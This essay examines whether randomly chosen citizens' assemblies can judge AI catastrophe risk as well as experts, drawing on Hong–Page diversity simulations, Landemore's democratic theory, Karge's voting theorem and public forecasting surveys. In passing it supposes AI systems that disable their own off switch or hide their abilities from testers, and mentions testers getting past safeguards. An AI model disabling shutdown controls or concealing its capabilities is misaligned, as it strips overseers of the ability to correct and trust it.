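Hong and Page arrange 2,000 answers in a ring and give each a random value between 0 and 100. A solver is a list of three different step sizes between 1 and 12, in a fixed order. Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity and Democracy*, follow one solver, (3, 8, 2), from answer 1987. Answer 1990, three places on, is worse, so the solver stays where it is. Answer 1995, eight places on, is better, so the solver moves there. From 1995 the three steps lead to answers 1997, 1998 and 3 (the ring wraps round), all of them worse. The solver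 is stuck at 1995, which has a value of 82.

There are 1,320 such lists (12 × 11 × 10). The program starts each solver at every answer in turn and scores it by the average value of the answers where it stops. The ten highest scorers form one group, and ten solvers drawn at random form the other. Each group uses relay search until no member can find a better answer.

In one typical run, the ten best averaged 87.1 when working alone and reached 93.2 together. The random ten averaged 85.6 alone but reached 94.7 together. Hong and Page also tried larger groups and longer steps, and averaged each set-up over 50 runs:

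| Set-up | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of 10, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| Groups of 20, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| Groups of 10, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the experiment with groups of nine on 1,000 random rings. The random group won 97.6% of the time, by about 2%.

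The result is solid, but the solvers hardly differ in ability. In the run above, the best of all 1,320 scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3, so a group loses very little by choosing its members at random. Every solver also has exactly three step sizes, whereas Page, according to Holman and colleagues, thinks that people with high IQ scores probably have more tools than others. Duijf cites a 2024 paper by Genta, who argues that the result fails once solvers have different numbers of step sizes. On technical questions about AI, the gap between a specialist and a randomly chosen citizen is surely much wider than three points in 87.

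### Why the random group wins

On one of Grim and colleagues' random rings, the step sizes 4 and 12 happened to work well, and all nine top solvers had both. Together they used only five of the twelve possible step sizes, while nine solvers drawn at random use about eleven on average. A group gets stuck when every answer it can check is worse than its current one, which happens much less often with eleven step sizes than with five.

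Thompson suggested instead that the group's randomness helped it, not its diversity, since random procedures often beat fixed ones in computing. She also showed that groups with the highest possible diversity, as Hong and Page measure it, do not generally beat random groups. But their measure compares two solvers' lists position by position, so it treats (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, although both solvers look at the same distances.

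Daniel Singer answered Thompson in 2019 with a better measure of diversity. As Duijf explains, it counts how much of the whole range of step sizes a group covers. Grim, Singer and colleagues then built groups that repeated step sizes as little as possible, and these groups clearly beat the random ones. So the variety of step sizes explains the groups' success, and drawing members at random is an easy way to get most of that variety.

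In the model, organisers of an assembly who knew how each person thinks could pick a better group than a lottery would. Landemore has considered seating extra people with rare ways of thinking and rejected it because of "the unpredictable nature of political questions", as Holman and colleagues report. On this view, organisers can't know in advance which ways of thinking a question will need. A lottery therefore makes sense unless organisers do know, in which case it gives up some of the advantage.

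### What happens when skill carries over

On a random ring, the value of one answer doesn't help predict the value of the next, so the top scorers were lucky. The step sizes 4 and 12 were in every top solver's list on the first ring that Grim and colleagues show, but in none of the top lists on the second or third. Grim and colleagues argue that expertise requires repeated success. Someone who is good at judging the fuel efficiency of this year's cars, for example, should also do well with next year's. Holman and colleagues tested for this by scoring solvers separately on the two halves of a random ring, and found that scores on the first half explained only 1% of the variation in scores on the second. They conclude that Hong and Page's result is about "problems where there are no real experts".

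Both teams smoothed the ring to make expertise possible. They gave random values only to answers some distance apart, with the average distance called the smoothing factor, and filled the gaps with straight lines so that neighbouring answers have similar values. At a factor of 1, performance on one half of the ring explained about 60% of performance on the other half, and at factors of 2 or more it explained at least 85%. On the smoother rings, nearly all the top solvers had step sizes 1 and 12. A step of 1 lets a solver climb its current slope, and a step of 12 lets it jump across a valley to the next one.

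Random groups did better than groups of top scorers up to a smoothing factor of about 4. Beyond that, the top scorers did slightly better. At a factor of 6, they averaged 0.760 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.756 for the random group.

At smoothing factors of 2 and 3, random groups still beat groups of top scorers, even though skill already carries over almost completely according to Holman and colleagues' figures. Grim and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they suggest that, with Hong and Page's other settings unchanged, diversity wins only where it is doubtful that the top scorers are experts.

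Diverse groups also regain their advantage when there are more approaches to choose from, because nine similar experts then cover a smaller share of the useful ones. At a smoothing factor of 8, the top scorers win when steps go up to 12, but random groups win when steps go up to 24. As a rough rule, Grim and colleagues found that random groups do better when the longest step is at least three times the smoothing factor.

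Reijula and Kuorikoski reached a related conclusion with their own model in 2021. According to Duijf, diverse groups in their study generally beat experts on complex problems, meaning ones that need several partial solutions and a good division of labour.

Group size also affects which group wins. In groups of three, the top scorers win at most settings, because three random solvers can't cover many step sizes. Growing from three to nine members helps random groups more than groups of top scorers. But in Hong and Page's figures, the random group's lead halves when the groups grow from 10 to 20, since the 20 best solvers are less alike than the 10 best. Once both groups cover every step size, they can get stuck only at the same answers. The groups in these simulations are all much smaller than an assembly of 150, and the ring model gives little reason to expect a large random group to keep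 its lead over an equally large group of experts.

### Relay search and tournament search

In tournament search, members all work on the same draft recommendation at once instead of taking turns, as they do in relay search. The group keeps the best version, and everyone starts again from it. Hong and Page reported that the choice between the two methods made no difference to their result. Grim and colleagues found that it makes a large difference on smoother rings. When steps can be longer than about 10, tournament search gives random groups a strong advantage, including at many settings where the top scorers win a relay. Nine experts who think alike will mostly produce similar versions of the draft, so the group has little to choose from.

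Tournament search also deals better with members who would move the group to a worse answer. In the four-answer example from the theorem, Vic could trap the group by moving it from c back to a. In a tournament, Vic's proposal of a would compete with Ruth's proposal of d, and the group would keep d. Members can therefore fail the capability condition without doing harm, provided the group recognises the best proposal. This makes shared scoring more important, because the whole group has to agree on the best of up to nine proposals at once. If members can't tell a good safeguard from a bad one, a persuasive bad proposal could win the round.

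Real people also misunderstand one another, and people who think differently may do so more often. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* (Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer, 2023) added communication errors to the ring model, and in some versions tied the errors to how much members differ. Diverse groups still tended to do better. But a way of working that limits the damage from misunderstandings on one kind of problem can increase it on another. Sometimes the errors even helped, perhaps because a mistake can move a stuck group to a new answer that is easier to improve on. Hankins and colleagues kept the shared-scoring assumption, though they call it considerably more restrictive than the model's other assumptions.

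Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020) tested a similar choice on people as well as in simulations. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains as Methods for Collective Problem-Solving* compares chains, in which each person builds on the last person's solution, with groups whose members work separately before someone picks the best solution. Which method did better depended on how complex the problem was and how much freedom each person had to change the solution.

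A large assembly can't hold one conversation, so it usually splits into tables. Grim, Bramson and colleagues, in *Representation in Models of Epistemic Democracy*, simulated small groups that search separately and then send representatives to continue the search. This worked about as well as having everyone search together, and in one version slightly better. If members can recognise good answers, splitting them up does little harm to the search. Taiwan's assembly on scam advertisements, with its tables of ten, had a roughly similar structure.

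### The best mix of experts and others

So far the choice has been between a group of top scorers and a random group, but an organiser can also combine them. Holman and colleagues tried every mix in groups of nine. On the original random ring with relay search, groups with up to three top scorers did about as well as fully random ones. Each further top scorer made the group worse, and a group made up entirely of top scorers was the worst of all. On smoother rings the best mix depends on how the group works:

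| Problem | Best group in relay search | Best group in tournament search |
|---|---|---|
| Random or nearly random values | The most varied group | The most varied group |
| Smoother values | 7 or 8 top scorers, 1 or 2 random members | 3 or 4 top scorers, 5 or 6 random members |

The figures for smoother problems come from an online supplement to *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. Eight experts in a group of nine is close to 90%, and four is about 45%. In relay search, the pattern is clear once the smoothing factor passes 8, and even a group of one expert and eight random members then beats the most varied group. In tournament search, groups with at least one expert and one random member beat both the all-expert and the all-random groups at every setting. A roughly even mix still did best in a tournament when the longest step was raised from 12 to 24.

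These proportions are uncertain because the charts behind them set the best group's score to 1 and the worst group's to 0 at each smoothing factor. The charts therefore show which mix scored highest but not by how much. The differences may be as small as the 0.004 between the pure groups at a smoothing factor of 6.

The random members also differ from lay people in that they can tell at once whether one answer is better than another, even though their step sizes are less useful than the top scorers'. Their counterpart in an assembly on AI would be someone from outside the field who can judge proposals about as well as a specialist. The simulations support giving such a person a seat, but finding out how real mixed panels behave would take experiments.

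### Which kind of problem AI catastrophe is

A diverse group has its best chance of outperforming the experts if preventing AI catastrophe resembles searching the random ring, and there are good reasons to think it does. Nobody has repeatedly prevented AI catastrophes, so we can't identify the experts by their track record. AI systems also change quickly, and a method that made one generation safe may fail on the next. Proposals that look almost alike may differ greatly in value. For example, an off switch that works and one that the system can disable could have nearly the same description.

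Solvers on the random ring don't know where the good answers are, but they see the exact value of any answer they look at. With AI catastrophe, people are unsure of the values too. The simulations show that diverse groups do well when nobody knows where to look, but they don't show that this holds when people also can't tell how good an answer is.

Other parts of the problem look smoother. A tester who got past one model's safeguards will probably have a better than average chance with the next model, and quickly learns whether an attack worked. Much of what is known about designing inspections in other industries probably applies to AI too. Someone who has seen how companies get round safety audits in aviation or banking is better placed to predict how AI companies might do it. That person may not be an AI specialist, and an assembly chosen by lot could easily include an auditor or a safety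 inspector.

For these parts, the simulations suggest a panel with a large share of experts and at least a few outsiders. Research on real groups points in a similar direction. The introduction to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that diversity matters more than individual ability when groups estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more on hard technical or mathematical problems. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe is the first kind of task, and finding a flaw in a technical safeguard is the second.

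In this kind of model, the choice of members may matter much less if organisers give an assembly a short list of policies. Duijf ran the ring model with only ten answers, and diverse and expert teams of nine did equally well. With so few answers, either team can probably look at nearly all of them.

Nobody has measured how smooth any question about AI is, and Holman and colleagues warn against choosing between democracy and rule by experts based on a model that hasn't been matched to the real problem. But their test for expertise works on people as well as on simulated solvers. They describe how Robert Hodgson had judges at the California State Fair wine competition taste the same wine several times without knowing it. Only about 10% of the judges rated it consistently, and those who were consistent one year were no more likely to be consistent the next. Researchers could similarly check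 whether the people who best predict AI developments one year are still among the best the next. They couldn't do this for predictions of catastrophe itself, because they would have no results to score.

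## From a small searching group to a voting public

Hong and Page's simulated groups had 10 or 20 members, and Landemore wants to draw a conclusion about whole nations. Landemore (2009), in *Democratic Reason*, proposes to generalise their result into a theorem of her own, according to which numbers trump ability. The argument runs in five steps:

1. Political problems are unpredictable, so nobody can tell in advance which knowledge or way of thinking the next one will need.
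2. People think differently from one another, so the cheapest way to make a group more cognitively diverse is to add people to it.
3. When a group searches for an answer, its cognitive diversity matters more than its members' average ability.
4. A larger group therefore tends to decide better, even if the newcomers lower the average ability.
5. No smaller group picked beforehand can expect to do as well across all political problems, so everyone should take part as equals.

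A mathematical result supports only the third step, and it compares groups of the same size, so it doesn't show what happens when a group grows. In Hong and Page's simulations, expanding the random group from 10 to 20 members barely raised its score, even though the capability condition kept the new members from making the group worse.

### Whether more people bring more of the right differences

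Landemore gives sensible reasons for the second step. People are born with different mental strengths, experience adds to the differences, and people who trained in the same school or trade tend to think alike. But the argument requires that adding people also adds *relevant* diversity, and no theorem proves that it does. In the ring model, diversity is automatically relevant because there are only twelve step sizes and any of them may help. In a real panel it may not be, since a member's unusual views on fishing quotas don't help the panel judge whether an AI system could disable its own off switch.

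Finding rare knowledge this way also takes many people and a lot of time. If one person in a thousand has the idea that a problem needs, a random group must have about 3,000 members to have a 95% chance of including such a person. If members speak in random order for two minutes each, the average wait to hear the idea is more than 33 hours. Landemore accepts that discussion breaks down beyond a certain size, and she recommends a smaller body of representatives, ideally drawn by lot. So for the searching part of politics, her argument for including everyone leads to an assembly that excludes nearly everyone.

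Landemore also concedes that larger groups aren't always more diverse, but she finds it more plausible that diversity rises with numbers than that it falls. Organisers could instead pick a small group for its variety, which worked better than a lottery in the ring model. She rejects this option because organisers can't know which kinds of expert a problem will need. Her argument therefore depends almost entirely on its first step, the claim that political problems are unpredictable.

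### Many heads, but why all of them?

The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to people who know more. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Is Democracy Going Out of Fashion?*, he grants that many heads can be better than a few but asks why Landemore needs all of them. He objects that she claims democracy beats any alternative, yet compares it with rule by a small elite and never considers a mild alternative such as an electorate without its most ignorant 5%. Brennan says 200 million voters could do worse than 195 million. He adds that Page expects crowds to do well only if their members are fairly sophisticated, and that Page's work may make a better case for many diverse experts than for many diverse non-experts.

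Brennan treats Hong and Page's theorem, which is about search, as a result about predictions, but the objection doesn't depend on that mistake. Ancell (2016), in *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)*, goes further, arguing that Hong and Page's results undermine Landemore's conclusion because they suggest that at least some non-democratic arrangements would do better than democracy. Romaniega likewise thinks the numbers argument, properly applied, would support a version of epistocracy, because ability still matters in it.

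Landemore's main reply is that different people know best on different issues, so no single group is wiser than everyone on all of them. That is a good answer to a permanent ruling class of experts, but a weaker one to Brennan's 95%, who would keep nearly all the country's ways of thinking. In a chapter answering Brennan, Landemore criticises his proposal to weight people's votes by their answers to questionnaires designed by randomly selected citizens. She calls it too elitist and says it ignores what experiments in deliberation have found. She also points out that Brennan, like her, wants randomly selected citizens to deliberate.

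For an assembly on AI, the dispute is about whether organisers should hold the lottery among all adults or only among those who pass a short test on how AI works. The test would remove some people who can't follow the briefings. But it would also let its writer decide which knowledge is relevant, and if the first step is right, nobody is in a position to decide that.

The choice between the few and the many also leaves out most real institutions, which mix the two. A ministry with inspectors, public hearings and scientific committees may gather more kinds of information than either 20 experts or 150 citizens in a room. Landemore accepts that a democracy may choose to hand a problem to experts. Once both sides allow mixtures, a result about groups made up only of experts or only of citizens does very little to settle their disagreement.

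### What changes when a nation votes once

Landemore illustrates group search with the film *Twelve Angry Men*. Eleven of the twelve jurors first vote guilty. The one doubter makes them review the evidence, and a juror who grew up in the slums says that nobody would use a switchblade the way the prosecution supposes. Another juror mentions the marks on a witness's nose, which show that she normally wears glasses and may not have seen what she described. Each point changes what the others think, and the jury eventually acquits.

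If the twelve jurors had decided by a single secret ballot, the verdict would have been guilty. The juror who knew about switchblades had voted guilty too, because he hadn't yet seen why his knowledge mattered. A national referendum resembles that single ballot. People may talk beforehand, but no voter can change the options on the paper or take over where another got stuck, so the simulations' relay and tournament methods have no counterpart in a referendum.

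Landemore sees deliberation as a way to find options and majority voting as a way to predict which one is best. For voting, she claims only that diversity matters as much as ability. Her example is an election in which some voters judge the candidates on social policy and others on the economy. Because they look at different things, their mistakes tend to offset each other. In a vote on pausing AI training, one person might consider whether the companies are honest and another whether rival countries would pause too.

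Adding voters may help little because, as Landemore notes, the number of considerations they use may stay small as the electorate grows, so that later voters mostly repeat the mistakes of earlier ones. She also accepts that majority rule amplifies a false belief the public shares. She thinks this is unlikely in a free society with minimally informed voters, because it requires both poor individual judgment and little diversity.

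### Karge's theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters judge independently. Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, drops that assumption and works out when a more independent group does better than a more competent one. Voters choose among several options, exactly one of which is right. Each may vote for as many options as they like, and the option with the most votes wins. An opinion leader, such as a pundit or a lobbyist, also approves some options, and each voter copies the leader with a certain probability instead of judging for themselves. The result depends on five quantities:

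- n is the number of voters.
- m is the number of options.
- Δp is the competence margin: how much likelier the average voter is, judging alone, to approve the right option than any given wrong one.
- π is the chance that a voter follows the leader.
- p̂ is the chance that the leader approves the right option.

Suppose first that the leader approves the right option. At worst the leader approves the wrong ones too, so the followers favour nobody. The voters who judge for themselves, a share 1 − π of the total, give the right option an expected lead per voter of

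A = Δp(1 − π)

If the leader approves only wrong options, the followers all vote against the right one, and its lead shrinks to

B = Δp(1 − π) − π

Chance can still wipe out a lead, but the probability of that falls quickly as the number of voters grows. Adding up the risk from each of the m − 1 wrong options gives Karge's guarantee:

chance of success ≥ 1 − (m − 1) × [p̂ × e^(−nA²/2) + (1 − p̂) × e^(−nB²/2)]

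Karge's example has 100 voters and 20 options. The competence margin is 0.4, each voter has a 10% chance of following the leader, and the leader is right 80% of the time. Then A is 0.36 and B is 0.26, and the group succeeds at least 85% of the time. About 13 of the 15 points of possible failure come from cases where the leader is wrong, which are only a fifth of all cases.

The theorem requires B to be positive, so π must be below Δp/(1 + Δp). With a margin of 0.4, voters must follow the leader less than about 29% of the time. With a margin of 0.1, the limit is about 9%. Above the limit, a large electorate can at best be sure of choosing what the leader would have chosen.

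Karge shows how little influence this can take with an election that the philosopher Zach Barnett devised. Half a million people choose between Daisy, the better candidate, and Donald, and each has a 50.5% chance of voting for Daisy. If they judge independently, the chance that Donald wins or ties is below one in a trillion. Now let 1% of voters follow a leader who is no wiser than they are. The other 495,000 give Daisy a lead of about 4,950 votes, but if the leader is mistaken, the 5,000 followers cancel it. The guarantee falls to 50.6%. (One per cent is in fact just over the theorem's limit for so thin a margin. Daisy's real chance in this example is nearer 74%, because she would still win almost half of the elections in which the leader backs Donald.)

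### When independence beats competence

Karge calls one group more diverse than another of the same size if its members are less likely to follow the leader. This differs from cognitive diversity, since a group whose members all reason the same way could count as diverse, and people from every kind of background could count as uniform if they all watch the same programme.

Take two groups of equal size. The competent group has a margin larger by λ, and the diverse group's chance of following is smaller by ε. When the leader is mistaken, the right option's leads are:

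- competent group: (Δp + λ)(1 − π) − π
- diverse group: Δp(1 − π + ε) − (π − ε)

Subtracting the first from the second leaves ε(1 + Δp) − λ(1 − π). The diverse group is therefore ahead when

ε > λ(1 − π)/(1 + Δp)

Karge's inequality is the same, except that it uses ≥ instead of >. The factor 1 + Δp appears because when a voter stops following, a wrong option loses a vote it was sure to get, and the voter's own judgment, worth Δp on average, counts again. Suppose one group has a margin of 0.5, another has a margin of 0.6, and voters in both follow the leader 20% of the time. The first group can make up for its lower competence by cutting its chance of following to just under 15%.

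The derivation uses only the mistaken-leader term, as though the leader were always wrong. This is harmless in a large group, because B is smaller than A, so the mistaken-leader term, which contains B, shrinks more slowly and eventually accounts for nearly all the risk. But in a group of 100 with a leader who is right 99% of the time, the competent group can keep a slightly better guarantee even where the inequality favours its rival. The inequality also compares worst-case guarantees, so the groups' actual chances of success may be ordered differently.

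The formula does give Landemore a provable version of numbers trumping ability, but it doesn't rely on Hong and Page. When the leader is mistaken, the majority's accuracy depends on n × B². Karge's 100 voters have a B of 0.26. A less competent public with a margin of 0.1, whose members follow the leader 5% of the time, has a B of 0.045. About 3,300 of its members do as well as Karge's 100, and a million do far better. But if they follow the leader 10% of the time, B is negative, and adding voters makes the majority more likely to repeat the leader's mistake.

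The advantage also needs far more people than an assembly has. For 150 members of the same public, choosing between two options with a leader who is right 80% of the time, the guaranteed chance of success is only 42%. Their real chance would be higher, but the formula gives no reason to prefer them to Karge's 100. The voting argument for lay judgment favours referendums, while the search argument favours groups small enough to talk.

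Brennan's missing 5% can matter here too, though for a reason that has little to do with ignorance. Suppose the margin is 0.1 throughout, and 95% of voters follow the leader 5% of the time, while the rest do so 90% of the time. The average is then 9.25%, just over the limit, and removing the most easily led 5% would bring the electorate under it. But a test of knowledge wouldn't necessarily identify those voters.

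### What Landemore proposes for frontier AI

Landemore's 2026 proposals rest mostly on other grounds. Her September essay with Tang begins with 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress at the frontier and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. They argue that the companies still can't simply slow down, because each fears its rivals, and the American and Chinese governments fear each other. The American companies' main argument against binding regulation is "If we slow down, China wins."

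Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game named after a parable of Rousseau's. Hunters can bring down a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag, so one leaves only after losing confidence in the others. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player gains by defecting whatever the others do. If the AI race is a stag hunt, the players need assurance that the others are slowing down too, not a world authority to force them. That assurance takes verification and a witness whom every side believes. In their proposal, a citizens' assembly independent of both the AI companies and national governments would be that witness.

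This argument rests on independence. Even an accurate panel of the world's best AI researchers would fail as a witness if Beijing thought that most of them worked for American companies. Diversity matters here because a body drawn from all of humanity is harder to dismiss as one side's instrument, whether or not varied groups solve problems better. But accuracy matters when the assembly has to set a pace, because a trusted witness who wrongly says it is safe to proceed is worse than no witness.

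The August essay sets out a broader plan in three stages. AI chatbots would first consult people around the world and draft a statement of what those people want the technology to do and never do. People would then deliberate with one another online. Finally, national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly. The reason Landemore gives most often is legitimacy: "More people, not fewer, need a say before consequential decisions are made." She applies this equally to losing control of AI and to governments losing their sovereignty.

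Landemore does make one empirical claim about quality, that public input can make a model better. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and used them to train a model, whose answers were in some areas less biased than the standard version's. This is evidence that ordinary people can improve how a chatbot treats its users, which they have plenty of experience with, but it doesn't test whether they can judge a catastrophe that nobody has experienced.

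In October, on Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws*, Landemore (2026) discussed why elected officials, technical experts and AI companies should not decide alone what AI is for. This is also a question about authority, because an expert who knows exactly how a model works has no special standing to say what it should be for.

### A problem that is both specialised and unpredictable

Landemore uses the Greek sophist Protagoras to explain when experts should give way. When the Athenian assembly discussed building a ship, it listened to the shipbuilders and shamed everyone else into silence. When it discussed the general direction of the city, anyone could speak. AI catastrophe raises both kinds of question. Whether testers could detect a model that hides its abilities is a technical question, like how to build a ship. How much risk to accept for faster medical progress is a question about society's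 direction. Deciding the pace of frontier AI involves both, so neither side can win the argument by pointing to only one.

In response to the objection that a complex world needs specialists, Landemore's book *Open Democracy* argues that experts can advise the citizens and that the citizens' diversity makes them competent as a group. Equality by Lot (2021), a blog on choosing representatives by lottery, notes that the book gives the first argument no more than a paragraph and the second several pages. On AI, the case for lay citizens has to rely much more on expert advice, because a diverse panel that nobody has briefed can't work out from its own experience whether a detection method is sound.

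Unpredictability alone doesn't justify a lottery either. Suppose that preventing the next disaster will need one of 20 specialisms, that nobody can say which, and that one adult in a thousand is trained in each. A random panel of 150 will probably miss the right specialist. A panel of 140, with seven people from each specialism, is certain to include one. If organisers can list the specialisms but can't tell which will be needed, they should seat a broad range of experts, as Brennan's remark about Page suggests.

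A lottery does better when the knowledge that turns out to matter is common among the public but nobody thought to recruit for it. For example, many safeguards rely on a person watching a screen and stepping in when a warning appears. Nurses, security guards and machine operators know how staff come to ignore an alarm that goes off too often. If one adult in ten has seen this happen at work, a random panel of 150 will include about 15 of them, and a panel of AI researchers may include none. The numbers argument is strongest on points like this, where ordinary working life has taught many people something specialists tend to miss.

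A global vote would be different, because few people have direct evidence about AI catastrophe and the competence margin may be small. Landemore's first stage would also have hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots from a handful of companies. She acknowledges that AI models tend to compress the world's moral diversity, and she wants the later stages to correct for it. In Karge's terms, the chatbots could become the opinion leader. If one voter in ten took the same wrong answer from them, a public with a margin of 0.1 could choose that answer, and adding more voters would not help.

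## Surveys and tests of what lay people can judge about AI

The jury theorem only requires voters to be right more often than not, but the capability condition requires that they never make an answer worse. Suppose a panel must choose between a sound and a flawed version of a safeguard, and each member independently picks the sound one 60% of the time. If 101 members vote, the majority picks the sound version about 98% of the time. If they instead take turns switching the panel to the version they prefer, the panel ends with the sound version only 60% of the time, however many members it has, because the result depends only on the last member's choice.

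Nobody meets the strict condition, so a practical test would measure how often a person improves a flawed answer (i) and how often they spoil a sound one (d). When members take turns, the panel holds the sound version i/(i + d) of the time in the long run. The members above have an i of 60% and a d of 40%, so their panel holds it 60% of the time. More cautious members, who fix a flawed answer only 10% of the time but spoil a sound one only 1% of the time, would hold it about 91% of the time. So people who know little can still be useful if they leave alone what they don't understand.

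### What people know, and whether they know it

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 48% had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. When asked which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. Only 18% were extremely or very confident in using chatbots, and 51% didn't use them at all. A panel of 150 that mirrored the sample would have about 27 confident users and about 75 non-users.

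These are self-reports, which are a poor guide to what people know. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) reviews earlier research and finds that how much people think they know about a subject, including AI, is often unrelated or only weakly related to how much they do know. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) had teachers rate themselves on 15 statements, such as being skilled at using AI for daily tasks, and answer 25 scenario questions that had right answers. Their self-ratings did not correspond to their scores on the questions.

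This matters more than a low average score would. People who recognized how little they knew would defer on technical points and keep their d low, but those who don't recognize it will sometimes confidently rewrite a sound test procedure.

### Where experts and the public differ

In results that Pew published in April 2025, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reported that 51% of the adults were more concerned than excited, compared with 15% of the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting competitions). In that survey, 57.5%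 of the experts, 69.8% of the superforecasters and 42% of the public thought a positive effect was likely.

These results don't measure lay error, because there is no correct answer to whether AI is "positive", and people whose careers depend on AI may want different things from it. The gap is better evidence of whether the two groups judge outcomes by the same standard than of how capable they are.

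The institute also asked how big a change AI will have made by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like the credit card, and 8 a technology of the century, like electricity. The public's average was 7.25, the superforecasters' 7.89 and the experts' 8.06. Over the previous nine months the superforecasters had raised their average by 0.39 and the public by 0.07. Nobody can score these answers before 2040, but although the public fears AI more than the experts do, it expects AI to bring less change, and its fears are probably mostly about something other than catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in tests of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers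 are campaigners who want public pressure for regulation, so they measured what moves people rather than what people can judge.

### How the wording changes the probability

In a study published in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates to estimate the chance that humanity will be extinct by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of low-probability events and gave their answer as "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Whatever the true figure is, at least one of those medians is wrong by a factor of more than 800.

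Both formats probably distort answers. Few people would think to write 0.00001%, so asking for a percentage pushes answers up, while a list of very rare events may pull them down. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute, speaking personally, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected the experts and superforecasters in the main study to be less affected, since the experts had already thought about the questions and the superforecasters were more fluent in probabilities. That prediction is plausible, but the organisers of the largest survey of AI researchers report in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that framing changes researchers' answers too. Researchers also disagree widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of their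 answers ran from 0% to 70%.

Results also depend on who is surveyed. At a public event at Harvard University, organisers adapted a question from the AI researchers' survey and offered ranges to choose from. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median answer before the event was the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for the researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, and the adapted question added an assumption, so lay judgment alone can't explain the tenfold gap.

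Question wording even changes how many people seem worried about AI. When asked directly in a poll, about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, according to Trippenbach and colleagues. For *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, Existential Risk Observatory used an open question, asking 300 people to list the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century. Only 24% included AI, with a margin of error of about five points. That is still a large rise from the observatory's earlier figures, which Rethink Priorities gives as about 7% in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands.

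Averaging people's answers can't remove the effect of a question's wording, because the wording pushes nearly everyone the same way. If a panel had to give a numerical estimate of extinction risk, its answer would depend largely on how the organisers phrased the question. Asking members which of two routes to catastrophe is more likely might be more reliable, though these surveys don't show whether people's rankings stay the same when their numerical estimates change.

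### Judging something that keeps doubling

People also tend to underestimate exponential growth. Trippenbach and colleagues cite experiments going back to 1975, including one in which highly educated people made this mistake even when they knew about the tendency. They argue that this is why month-by-month scenarios such as "AI 2027" feel unrealistic to many readers. They cite no experiment on AI itself, but the institute's 2026 survey comes close to one.

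It asked about the time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR: the length of software task, in hours of human expert work, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened in April, the best system had a horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success. The groups' median forecasts were:

| | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Year the horizon reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
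| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |

The public's median forecasts imply that the first doubling takes eight months and the next 1.4 doublings, from 3 hours to 8, take about ten years. METR's horizons at 50% success doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, and at that pace 1.4 doublings take under a year. Some respondents may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, such as shortages of chips or power, and the two medians needn't come from the same people. But the pattern is what one would expect from people who treat exponential growth as linear. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured a system's horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes, above the public's forecast for the end of the year.

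Specialists make the same mistake on a smaller scale. The experts' figures imply that 1.2 doublings will take three or four years. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes a January forecast that the horizon at 50% success would grow from about 5 hours to 24 by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. Less precise measurements make it harder to notice that a forecast was too low.

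### Lay forecasters on questions with known answers

Forecasting tournaments allow a fairer test, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. For *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) recruited 500 members of the public, through Facebook and the survey site Prolific, and 39 superforecasters. The questions came from prediction markets and from data series on subjects like conflict and the economy. They scored each forecast by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

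The public's median forecast scored 0.121 and the superforecasters' 0.096. So a lay crowd does far better than ignorance and clearly worse than skilled forecasters. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the public, who had an hour for 20 questions, while the superforecasters had nine days and could discuss each other's forecasts from about halfway through. A citizens' assembly would also have time and discussion. On the other hand, 0.121 is the score of a median drawn from about 49 people per question, and a typical individual would do worse. (The comparison also includes some market questions that hadn't resolved, which Karger and colleagues scored against the market's own forecast.)

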